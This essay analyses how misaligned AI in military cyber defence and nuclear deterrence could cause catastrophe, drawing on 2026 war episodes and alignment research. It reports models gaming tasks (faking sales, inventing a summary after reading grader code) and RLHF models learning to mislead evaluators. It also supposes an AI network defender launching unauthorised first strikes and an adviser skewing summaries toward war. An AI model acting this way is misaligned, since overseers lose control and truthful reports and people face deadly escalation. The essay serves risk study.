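# How misaligned AI in cyber defence and nuclear deterrence could cause an existential catastrophe

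## Background on alignment failures, cyber operations and nuclear deterrence

An AI system is misaligned when it works competently towards something other than what its operators intended. In most settings the result is a bad answer or a broken program. But armed forces now use AI to guard computer networks, sift warning data and advise commanders, where a misaligned system could start or widen a war. If the war became nuclear, it might end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers.

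Suppose a state orders an AI system to keep its military networks free of intrusions. The system detects signs that a rival is preparing an intrusion and disables the rival's computers first, because that is the safest course by the measure its designers gave it. This is a preemptive attack, a first strike made in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent, and no person chose it. The rival may only have been gathering information, but it now has to decide how to respond to an attack.

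A second failure begins with a system that a state builds to prevent war. The system reads sensor data, estimates what the enemy is about to do, and recommends or triggers responses, so that the enemy expects retaliation for any attack. In a crisis, it responds to each enemy move with a stronger one. If the rival has a similar system, the two can escalate from manoeuvres to missile strikes before either leader has understood the first report. Writers call this a flash war, meaning a conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can intervene.

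### What misalignment means and where it comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI systems misaligned if their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. For a weapon, those intentions can differ widely, so the most useful standard is what the command that activated it intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a narrower term, "developer-aligned", for a system that robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and separates alignment from control. On this account, an aligned system stays controllable, and people may still be able to restrain a misaligned one with enough safety measures. Whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable system is disputed. Alignment in this sense doesn't rule out war, since a perfectly aligned weapon would still fight one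 if its owners wanted it to.

Misalignment has two main sources, which can occur in the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls them goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. Goal misspecification occurs when the training objective fails to capture what developers want. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system learns a goal that looks right during training but proves wrong in use.

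When an objective is misspecified, an AI system can meet it in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, a military command might score its AI network defender by the number of successful intrusions per month. The defender could lower that number by securing the network, but it could get the same score by wrecking every foreign computer that might attempt an intrusion.

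Current language models fairly readily game their tasks, scoring well by doing something unintended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for this in eight settings. In one, the model plays a salesperson who is short of a quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, one of the task files is empty, and only a loose check, visible to the model, will grade its answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards successful answers), the later version gamed its tasks between 32%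 and 170% more often. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of the task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The mechanism plausibly carries over to military systems, though the percentages don't, because the tests were mostly office chores and coding problems and labs have since replaced the models.

In goal misgeneralization, an AI system learns the wrong goal even though its designers specified the objective correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a small grid world that gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but they protected the agent and destroyed any monster that ran into it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after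 the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended.

The parallel with defence is uncomfortable. Military exercises usually contain an enemy who attacks, so a system that learns from exercises may learn to treat every crisis as the opening of a war. More varied training fixed the problem in the grid world, but there the researchers knew which situations were missing. Nobody has records of a nuclear war to train on. ("Goal" here describes behaviour, incidentally. The definition that Shah and colleagues give does not require the system to want anything, or to hold an internal picture of its aim.)

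### Malfunction, factual error and misuse

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a misaligned agent, which competently pursues the wrong goal, can do much worse than a broken one. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and a partner bot showed it the way during training. When the researchers turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, did nothing coherent and scored about zero. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and scored far below zero, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

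A military example of a malfunction would be a faulty early-warning radar that reports missiles when none have been launched. In a factual error, the system works but its conclusion is false. For example, a language model that summarises intelligence might invent a detail that makes a rival's military exercise look like a mobilisation. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, discuss terrorists who use drone swarms to deliver chemical or biological weapons. Those drones would be doing what their users wanted. It is also misuse, or at least an attack, when an enemy hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in the data it reads.

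The network defender from the opening may have accurate information and working parts, and nobody may have tampered with it. It strikes because striking serves its objective. A rough test for this kind of failure is whether the system would still act if its information were accurate. If it would, its objective is suspect. The test is only rough because a bad objective can also produce false reports. If designers penalise a missed attack far more heavily than a false alarm, the system will report attacks too readily, and each false report will look like a factual error even though the objective caused it.

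### Defending a network and attacking one

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short guide for members of Congress, describes offensive cyber operations as intended to project power by force in and through cyberspace, and defensive ones as protecting the Defense Department's networks or other friendly ones. The two differ in purpose, but their techniques overlap a good deal. Much defence takes place inside the defended network, where staff install security updates, block suspicious traffic and isolate infected machines. But the primer also counts some operations outside that network as defence. Under the American strategy of "defend forward", such operations disrupt or halt hostile activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. This may involve disrupting an adversary's network when the defender only suspects hostile activity.

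Defenders have sensible reasons to enter other people's networks. An attacker works from computers that the defender does not own, often ones hijacked from third parties, and if the defender blocks one, the attacker moves to the next. From inside the attacker's network, a defender can see the tools before anyone uses them, learn who is responsible and perhaps shut the operation down. But if the network's owner finds the intruder, they have little way of telling whether it came to watch, to defend or to prepare an attack.

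US law sets some limits on cyber operations abroad. The defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year lets the Defense Department take proportional action in foreign cyberspace in response to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks". Policy has since leaned towards acting earlier. The strategy that the White House released on 6 March 2026 promises companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the priority on preemptive disruption a major departure, while the law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds the strategy consistent with the first Trump administration's idea of "defend forward". Skadden has the better case on "defend forward" itself,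 since the Defense Department's 2022 strategy kept it too. In American usage, an order to "defend the network" can already cover action inside someone else's network.

### Deterrence and the escalation ladder

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make the attack not worthwhile. A nuclear threat depends on the forces that would survive an attack and could carry it out. Strategists call these second-strike forces, and missile submarines are the usual example because an enemy can't count on finding them all. When both sides have such forces, neither gains by striking first.

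In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, call this condition strategic stability, meaning that nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch the first nuclear strike. It can fail when a state believes a nuclear attack is imminent, because that state may see a strike on the opponent's nuclear weapons as its best remaining option. A technology that helps one side find and destroy the other's missiles can therefore make both less safe, even if it works perfectly.

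Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Strategists often picture it as a ladder, an image made famous by the American strategist Herman Kahn in the 1960s. Threats and shows of force are on the low rungs, conventional battle is in the middle and all-out nuclear war is at the top. The two sides in a conflict may rank the same act differently, so a step that one government regards as modest may cross a line that the other regards as critical. For example, China declares that it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States reserve the right to use them first, including against some non-nuclear threats.

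The SIPRI paper distinguishes three kinds of escalation: deliberate, which a state intends; inadvertent, in which a state fails to foresee that its act will cross a rival's threshold; and accidental, which results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. Maas and colleagues add catalytic escalation, in which a third party's interference sets two nuclear states against each other. Escalation caused by a misaligned system fits none of these categories neatly. It looks accidental if the system exceeded its authority, but is closer to inadvertent if the system's owners gave it the authority to act and failed to foresee how it would use it.

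### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect attacks and order nuclear use. Satellites and early-warning radars detect a launch. Communication links carry the data to command centres, where analysts interpret it and brief whoever has the authority to decide. Any order then goes to launch control centres, submarines or aircraft, whose crews execute it. Maas and colleagues' definition also includes preventing unauthorised use, which conflicts with the other tasks because each extra check takes time. Time is shortest under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands.

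States differ in how far their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems also support conventional operations. The United Kingdom keeps its nuclear weapons only at sea, and its NC3 does not support conventional operations. In other countries, the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an adversary who interferes with them for conventional reasons may appear to be trying to stop the United States from detecting a nuclear attack.

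### Approval, veto and absence

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before the system can take it. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself but a person can stop it. The human is out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the system's actions. The difference between approval and veto matters when the person is slow, confused or cut off, because a system that needs approval then does nothing, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead.

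These labels describe decisions more than weapons. Navies have fired homing torpedoes since the Second World War. A person decides to fire, and the torpedo then steers itself. A sentry gun that South Korea briefly deployed on its border with North Korea had an optional autonomous mode, so changing a setting could change the level of human control. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator involved.

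Governments have been most careful with nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly by mid-2025 that they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. These statements cover the final decision but leave open how much of the work before it is done by machines. A leader who approves a launch based on an AI's assessment still formally exercises human control.

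### Where the worry came from

Fear of automated launch goes back to the Cold War. Maas and colleagues recall that in the late 1980s Alan Borning called for close scrutiny of whether computers in nuclear command could do the jobs planners gave them. In the Soviet Union, Boris Raushenbakh warned that "total computerization of any battle system is fraught with grave danger", but the Soviet government built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching its arsenal if an attack cut off the leadership.

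The worry about machines with the wrong goals has a separate and longer history. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces it from Samuel Butler's writing in 1863 through the computing pioneer Alan Turing to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 attributed the danger to the difficulty of matching "the purpose put into the machine" to what people actually want. For decades this literature had little to do with weapons. It typically concerned a future AI of great general ability, built by civilians, that escapes its makers' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes loss of control largely in those terms, and says it would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. A military system differs mostly in the opportunity it has. It may not need to evade oversight to do enormous harm, because its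 owners have connected it to the weapons.

Researchers have only recently connected these two lines of thought. Maas and colleagues observed in 2023 that people studying global catastrophes had paid relatively little attention to military AI, and asked which uses of it could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They judged that autonomous weapons such as drone swarms probably could not in the near term, partly because someone would have to build so many of them. They were considerably more worried about AI in, around or directed against nuclear forces. A million deaths is far short of extinction, so their conclusion is about catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

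Critch and Russell classify AI risks by who is accountable. The last of their six types, "state weaponization", covers AI that states deploy in war, civil war or law enforcement. They discuss it briefly, focusing on drones and on AI that might help negotiate peace. A misaligned deterrence system that started a war would presumably count as state weaponization, because its makers built it to threaten harm, even though none of them wanted the war. The network defender fits better under "worse than expected", where they discuss alignment. Two states' systems that escalate in response to each other resemble "diffusion of responsibility". Their example of that type is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People intervened afterwards and reversed the damage, which would be impossible after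 an exchange of missiles.

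## How military decisions pass to AI and what human approval still catches

The network defender and the deterrence system can do harm only once an armed force has given them a part in its decisions. By late 2026 the United States had, at least in public, given AI a larger part in its military decisions than any other major power had. It mostly uses software that recommends actions for people to approve. Its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best-documented case so far of AI use in a large military campaign. The press reported two failures from that war, and they offer some evidence of what human approval catches.

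### What armed forces use AI for

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, a command platform made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and it now shows commanders intelligence, maps and target lists on one screen. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and according to a book on Project Maven, the programme sped up targeting further, to 5,000 targets in a single day. Public accounts do not make clear how the work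 was divided between Claude and the older parts of Maven.

A supplier's refusal is a weak limit on military AI if the military can switch to another supplier. Desmarais (2026) reports that Anthropic refused before the campaign to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the administration ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's tools, but Central Command was still using Claude through Maven when the strikes began. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

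Most military AI does more routine work than drawing up target lists. Officials want it in nearly every part of their work, from sifting raw intelligence to budgeting and supply chains, according to the CNN reporting summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". An office chatbot has no formal authority, but its output can still shape a decision if an analyst passes it up the chain of command.

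The largest plans concern drones. On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. According to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare. The command does not exist yet. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), it needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027, and an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. An "autonomous" drone may still need a person's approval before it fires, so outsiders can infer little from the label about how much authority the machines will have.

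Cyber defence is harder to see from outside, because armed forces generally keep secret which responses their defensive systems may take without human approval. Known examples of AI in this work include a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems searched large pieces of software for security flaws. In the final, in August 2025, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them without human help. Army Cyber Command has also tried out an AI tool called Panoptic Junction to watch its networks for signs of intrusion. Defending one's own machines in these ways carries little risk of war, so responses outside one's own networks matter most here.

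Outsiders know much less about China and Russia. Chinese military planners have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, and researchers at Georgetown University counted 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military procurement records from 2020. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's open model Llama to answer intelligence questions. These contracts and research papers are better evidence of what the army wants than of what its units use.

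Company claims are weaker evidence still. The Chinese firm Jing'an boasted that in a few days around the start of February 2026 it had used ship and flight data to lock onto more than 100 US warships. US officials and former analysts doubt that such firms can penetrate American stealth communications, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, though the rise of these companies worries them anyway. Public data can in fact go a fair way. Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had built a tool with Claude's help to track US naval positions from public sources, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. (That was misuse, since Claude did what the user wanted.)

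Much of the evidence about Russia comes from Ukraine, its enemy. Ukrainian military intelligence believes the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can find and select targets by itself. Ukraine recovers the wreckage, so it is well placed to know, but it also has reasons to stress the threat. None of this evidence establishes whether China or Russia uses AI to prepare decisions for a headquarters, as the United States does with Maven.

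### Why authority drifts to the machine

Authority usually moves to software in small steps, each taken for a sensible reason. The first step is sorting data, because satellites, drones and intercepted messages produce far more than analysts can read. The software passes on a fraction of this material, and people then choose among the items it ranked highly. They can reject a bad target, but they are unlikely to ask about a fact that never reached them.

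Time also limits how carefully reviewers can check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work in parallel, so the time available for each target depends on the number of staff. Part of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer. In a 2024 study, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army corps using Maven could match the targeting work of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, each of 1,000 targets a day could get about 29 minutes of one person's time. At 5,000 targets a day, each would get less than six minutes. These figures are illustrative because the number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public.

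Rivalry also pushes militaries to hand decisions to AI. American officials argue that they must not fall behind in AI in case they one day have to fight China or another adversary that stays ahead of them. If one side takes an hour to approve a move and the other takes a minute, the slower side is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Each side then has a reason to shorten its approvals, even if both would prefer slow ones. A guess about the rival's speed is enough to create this pressure, even if the guess is wrong, and the thin public record on China and Russia leaves much to guesswork.

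Human checks also come to feel like a formality over time, because most days of careful checking turn up nothing. If 99 of every 100 recommendations are sound, a reviewer who spends 29 minutes on each gets through about 25 in a 12-hour shift and encounters a bad one roughly every fourth shift. Yet at 1,000 targets a day, the same error rate puts ten bad targets on the daily list.

Something like this reportedly happened in Gaza, where Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. This is according to reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, summarised in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military disputes this account and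 describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. If the sources are right, a person approved each strike but provided very little check on the system.

In the United States, policy adds to the pressure. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute, and it requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also sets a one-month deadline. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means ensuring that models are reliable and controllable, but it assigns no office or money to that work. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but criticise these omissions. They think that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and then bypass it. Adoption is probably patchier than the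 strategy suggests, since the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two days later, CNN published a story that illustrated their point.

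### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had supplied the report's central claim, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

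An analyst at a special operations command had intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and, as Schuler recounts, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much damage as the first, because most people know to doubt an answer in a chat window, but the officers who received the report saw a familiar military document.

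Commanders treated the report as accurate and began to prepare an interception. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation, according to a long extract from the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with the discovery, apparently because it misread CNN. The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

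CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was headed, according to the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The published accounts do not identify the chatbot or give the wording of the analyst's question. It is also unclear whether the answer came with sources the analyst could have checked. Keating adds that nobody outside knows how officials eventually found the error. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN.

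The account also lacks official confirmation. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate. All three hold senior positions on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, so their concern carries some weight. But their letter cites public reports, and the material they released does not independently establish what happened (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). For now the account rests on four anonymous people who spoke to one news organisation.

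One of those people said that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but a case from 1993 gives some reason to doubt it. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The Chinese government was furious, but there was no fighting. American intelligence made that mistake without AI. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than an agreed inspection in port, because a frightened crew or a nearby warship could have turned it into a fight. Even so, several more things would have had to go wrong before the two countries were at war.

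### The strike on the school in Minab

Nobody caught the other error in time. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission put the total death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by late September.

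People disagree about how much AI was to blame. Most accounts trace the mistake to old data. Before the strike, US personnel had ignored warnings about outdated entries in the database, according to a July CNN report summarised by Vaso Sgourdou (2026) for HuffPost Greece. If the database was wrong, the AI merely passed on the error, and an analyst with a paper map might have made the same mistake.

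A later Bloomberg investigation gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Citing officials involved in a Pentagon review, it listed four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays these findings, but its headline overstates them because AI is only one of the four causes. The retired general David Petraeus accepts that AI helped with the targeting but believes a person made the final decision. AI's role remains unresolved because the Pentagon has not published its review.

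The two explanations are more compatible than the argument suggests. Old data explains why the site could look like a valid target, but a second failure left the mistake uncorrected until launch. Human analysts used to spend hours on the work that the military gave to the targeting system, and they might have used some of that time to look at a recent image. Cuts to the office that works to protect civilians removed another chance to catch the mistake. Petraeus's point is consistent with this, because a person can make the final decision with nothing to go on except the outdated entry and a recommendation that repeats it.

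Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. These changes should help catch entries that conflict with newer information elsewhere in the system, but much less so if the checking software relies on the same records as the software it checks.

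### Automation bias

Psychologists call the human side of these failures automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

For their 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings. Half of the students also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The aid was usually right, but it failed to announce a few events and gave wrong advice a few times. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew that. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events.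 When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than military officers. But airline pilots made the same kinds of error in related simulator studies, so experience does not seem to prevent these errors.

Chatbots may make the problem worse, because they give reasons as well as answers. In experiments published in January 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School asked 1,372 participants to solve reasoning puzzles. Some could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".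 Defense One (2026) has linked it to intelligence analysts, who may stop using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

People who know a little about AI may even use its advice less well than people who know nothing about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a bit more tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The Pentagon is now giving chatbots to three million people, many of whom presumably know just enough about AI to trust it too much.

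Oversight also depends on how often a chatbot is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made things up on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models do better, but this may make oversight harder in one way, because people get very little practice catching errors from an adviser that is hardly ever wrong.

Defenders of these tools fairly reply that people also make mistakes without them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. An armed force could therefore make fewer errors overall with AI and still be worse at noticing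 the ones that remain.

### Two readings of the ship episode

On a hopeful reading of the ship episode, human approval worked. Officials checked the evidence behind the report, found the mistake and stopped an armed boarding before anyone got hurt. An automatic system acting on the same false report would have gone ahead. People who call for a human in the loop want this kind of judgement, and their usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a computer's report of American missiles.

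A gloomier reading is that several people had a chance to question the false answer and did not. The analyst accepted it, the report went out to other parts of the military, and commanders sent up aircraft because of the report. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors and described no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when the military selects targets. Different parts of the military use different tools under different safety procedures.

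Which reading is right depends largely on why the officials looked again. If American forces always re-examine the intelligence before they board a foreign ship, the check is part of the procedure and would probably catch the next error too. If somebody simply had a doubt, the outcome was partly luck. The check came late, but that could have happened in either case.

Even if this kind of check were reliable, it would not work for every decision. A ship takes hours to intercept, and a plan to board a Chinese one is likely to get the attention of senior people. The school in Minab was one of about 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, and whatever review it received did not prevent the strike. Public cases are also unrepresentative. The press learned about the ship because officials discovered the error, and about Minab because the missiles hit a school. A false report that leads to a strike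 on an empty warehouse may never become public. The gloomier reading seems more accurate, although a single episode known through anonymous sources can't support much confidence.

### An adviser with the wrong objective

These episodes were errors, and nobody has shown that any of them involved misalignment. If the database had recorded a school in Minab, Maven would presumably not have recommended the site, which suggests that the problem was bad information rather than a bad objective. The chatbot gave a false answer about a ship's cargo, but there is no evidence that it was steering the military towards a boarding. Error and misalignment overlap slightly, because a poor training objective can make errors more common. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models make things up partly because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing confidently over admitting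 ignorance. That would still weaken the model's answers in general, without favouring any particular military action.

A misaligned adviser would be harder to catch, because its mistakes would all be in the same direction. Suppose a navy trains an AI adviser to warn of attacks and penalises it heavily for each attack it misses. In a tense week, the adviser processes forty reports about a rival's fleet. Thirty-six are consistent with a routine exercise and four suggest preparations for an attack. The adviser puts the four at the top of the commander's summary and leaves out most of the others. Every statement in the summary is true, and its sources are reliable. A careful commander who relies on it will conclude that an attack is likely.

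Extra care would have helped with the Chinese ship, because the report contained a false claim that someone could have checked against the evidence. It helps this commander much less, because rereading the four reports, or confirming that each is genuine, only makes the attack look more certain. The commander needs to see the other thirty-six but has no particular reason to ask for them.

An adviser may also learn to pursue approval itself. If its designers score it by how often commanders accept its recommendations, it can raise its score by recommending better actions or by making weak ones look better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found the second effect in a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. The researchers did not tell the model to mislead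 anyone. People had a few minutes to judge whether its answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

Those tasks were very different from military command, and no military AI adviser is publicly known to have behaved like this. A navy could also compare its adviser's warnings with what happened afterwards and correct any bias. This works for common events such as equipment failures or routine patrols, but it works badly for an attack by a major power because there are hardly any examples to compare. If a warning leads to a preemptive attack, the navy also can't observe whether the enemy would have attacked otherwise.

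An approver could still catch a skewed summary by checking the raw intelligence, as the officials did in the spring. But this works only if the approver can get the intelligence without going through the adviser, and if the decision can wait until someone has read it. The officials in the ship case apparently had both access and time, but a commander facing an apparent intrusion into a military network may have neither.

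## How a mandate to defend networks can lead to a first strike

A navy's AI adviser has to persuade a commander to act, but some AI network defenders can act by themselves. Suppose a military lets such an agent block, isolate and disrupt hostile computers without asking for approval, and tells it to minimise the expected damage to its own network. Under some conditions, attacking first is the best way to follow this instruction, even though it sounds purely defensive.

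### When a strike beats waiting

The agent faces one rival and has two options, to strike now or to wait. Let p be the chance that the rival attacks if the agent waits, and L the damage that attack would do, so that waiting costs pL on average. If the agent disables the rival's computers first, the chance of an attack falls to p′. But the strike itself costs c, which covers the effort and the secret tools it gives away, and there is a chance q that it provokes a war, which would cost W. Striking therefore costs c + p′L + qW on average. An agent that minimises expected damage strikes when this is less than pL, which rearranges to:

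(p − p′)L > c + qW

The left side is the damage the strike averts, and the right side is its price.

Suppose an attack on the network would cause a loss of L = 100, and a first strike would cut its probability from p = 0.1 to p′ = 0.02 but cause a loss of c = 2 itself. If war is left out of the calculation, the agent strikes, because the strike reduces the expected loss from an attack by 8. If the strike also brings a 5% chance of a war a hundred times as bad as the attack (q = 0.05 and W = 10,000), the expected loss from war is qW = 500, and the agent waits. It strikes only if qW is below 6.

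If W is 10,000, six corresponds to a chance of war of only 6 in 10,000. An agent strikes if it puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 but waits if it puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of war that precisely, so near the threshold the agent's behaviour depends on an estimate that is close to a guess.

A human general considering a first strike makes roughly the same comparison as the agent, and striking may even be the right choice if the threat is real and the general has accounted for the harm a war would do. The agent is misaligned when its estimate of harm omits or underweights something its operators care about, and it then competently minimises that estimate.

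The formula also doesn't include when the attack would come. Lawyers and strategists distinguish a preemptive strike, against an imminent attack, from a preventive one, against an attack that may come years later. Operators might accept preemptive strikes but reject preventive ones. An agent whose p covers the next ten years will treat them alike.

An agent has no reason to attack if it can lower the risk enough by patching and isolating machines. If a strike always eliminates four-fifths of the risk, as in the example, it is worthwhile only while p is above 2.5%, even if the agent ignores the possibility of war. But the military networks of a major power presumably face a higher risk than that in most years.

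### How the cost of war drops out

qW drops out of the agent's calculation most simply when its objective counts only intrusions. A war then adds nothing to the agent's loss unless somebody breaks into the network during it. Counting all damage to the network may not prevent a strike, because W then can't exceed the value of the network, however many cities the war destroys. Suppose destroying the whole network would count as a loss of 110, slightly worse than the attack the agent fears. If q is 5%, qW is only 5.5, and the agent still strikes.

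Training can have the same effect even when the objective is sound. Developers can train cyber agents on ranges, which are closed imitations of real networks. A range has servers, users and intruders, but it is unlikely to include a foreign government that might retaliate with missiles. An agent that learns there by trial and error can strike back ten thousand times without starting a war. Even if the objective included a huge penalty for war, the penalty would never be applied, so the agent would learn nothing from it. This is goal misgeneralization, as with the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. An agent built on a language model will have been trained on text about wars and may know that a strike could cause one, but whether that knowledge affects its actions depends on what the training rewarded.

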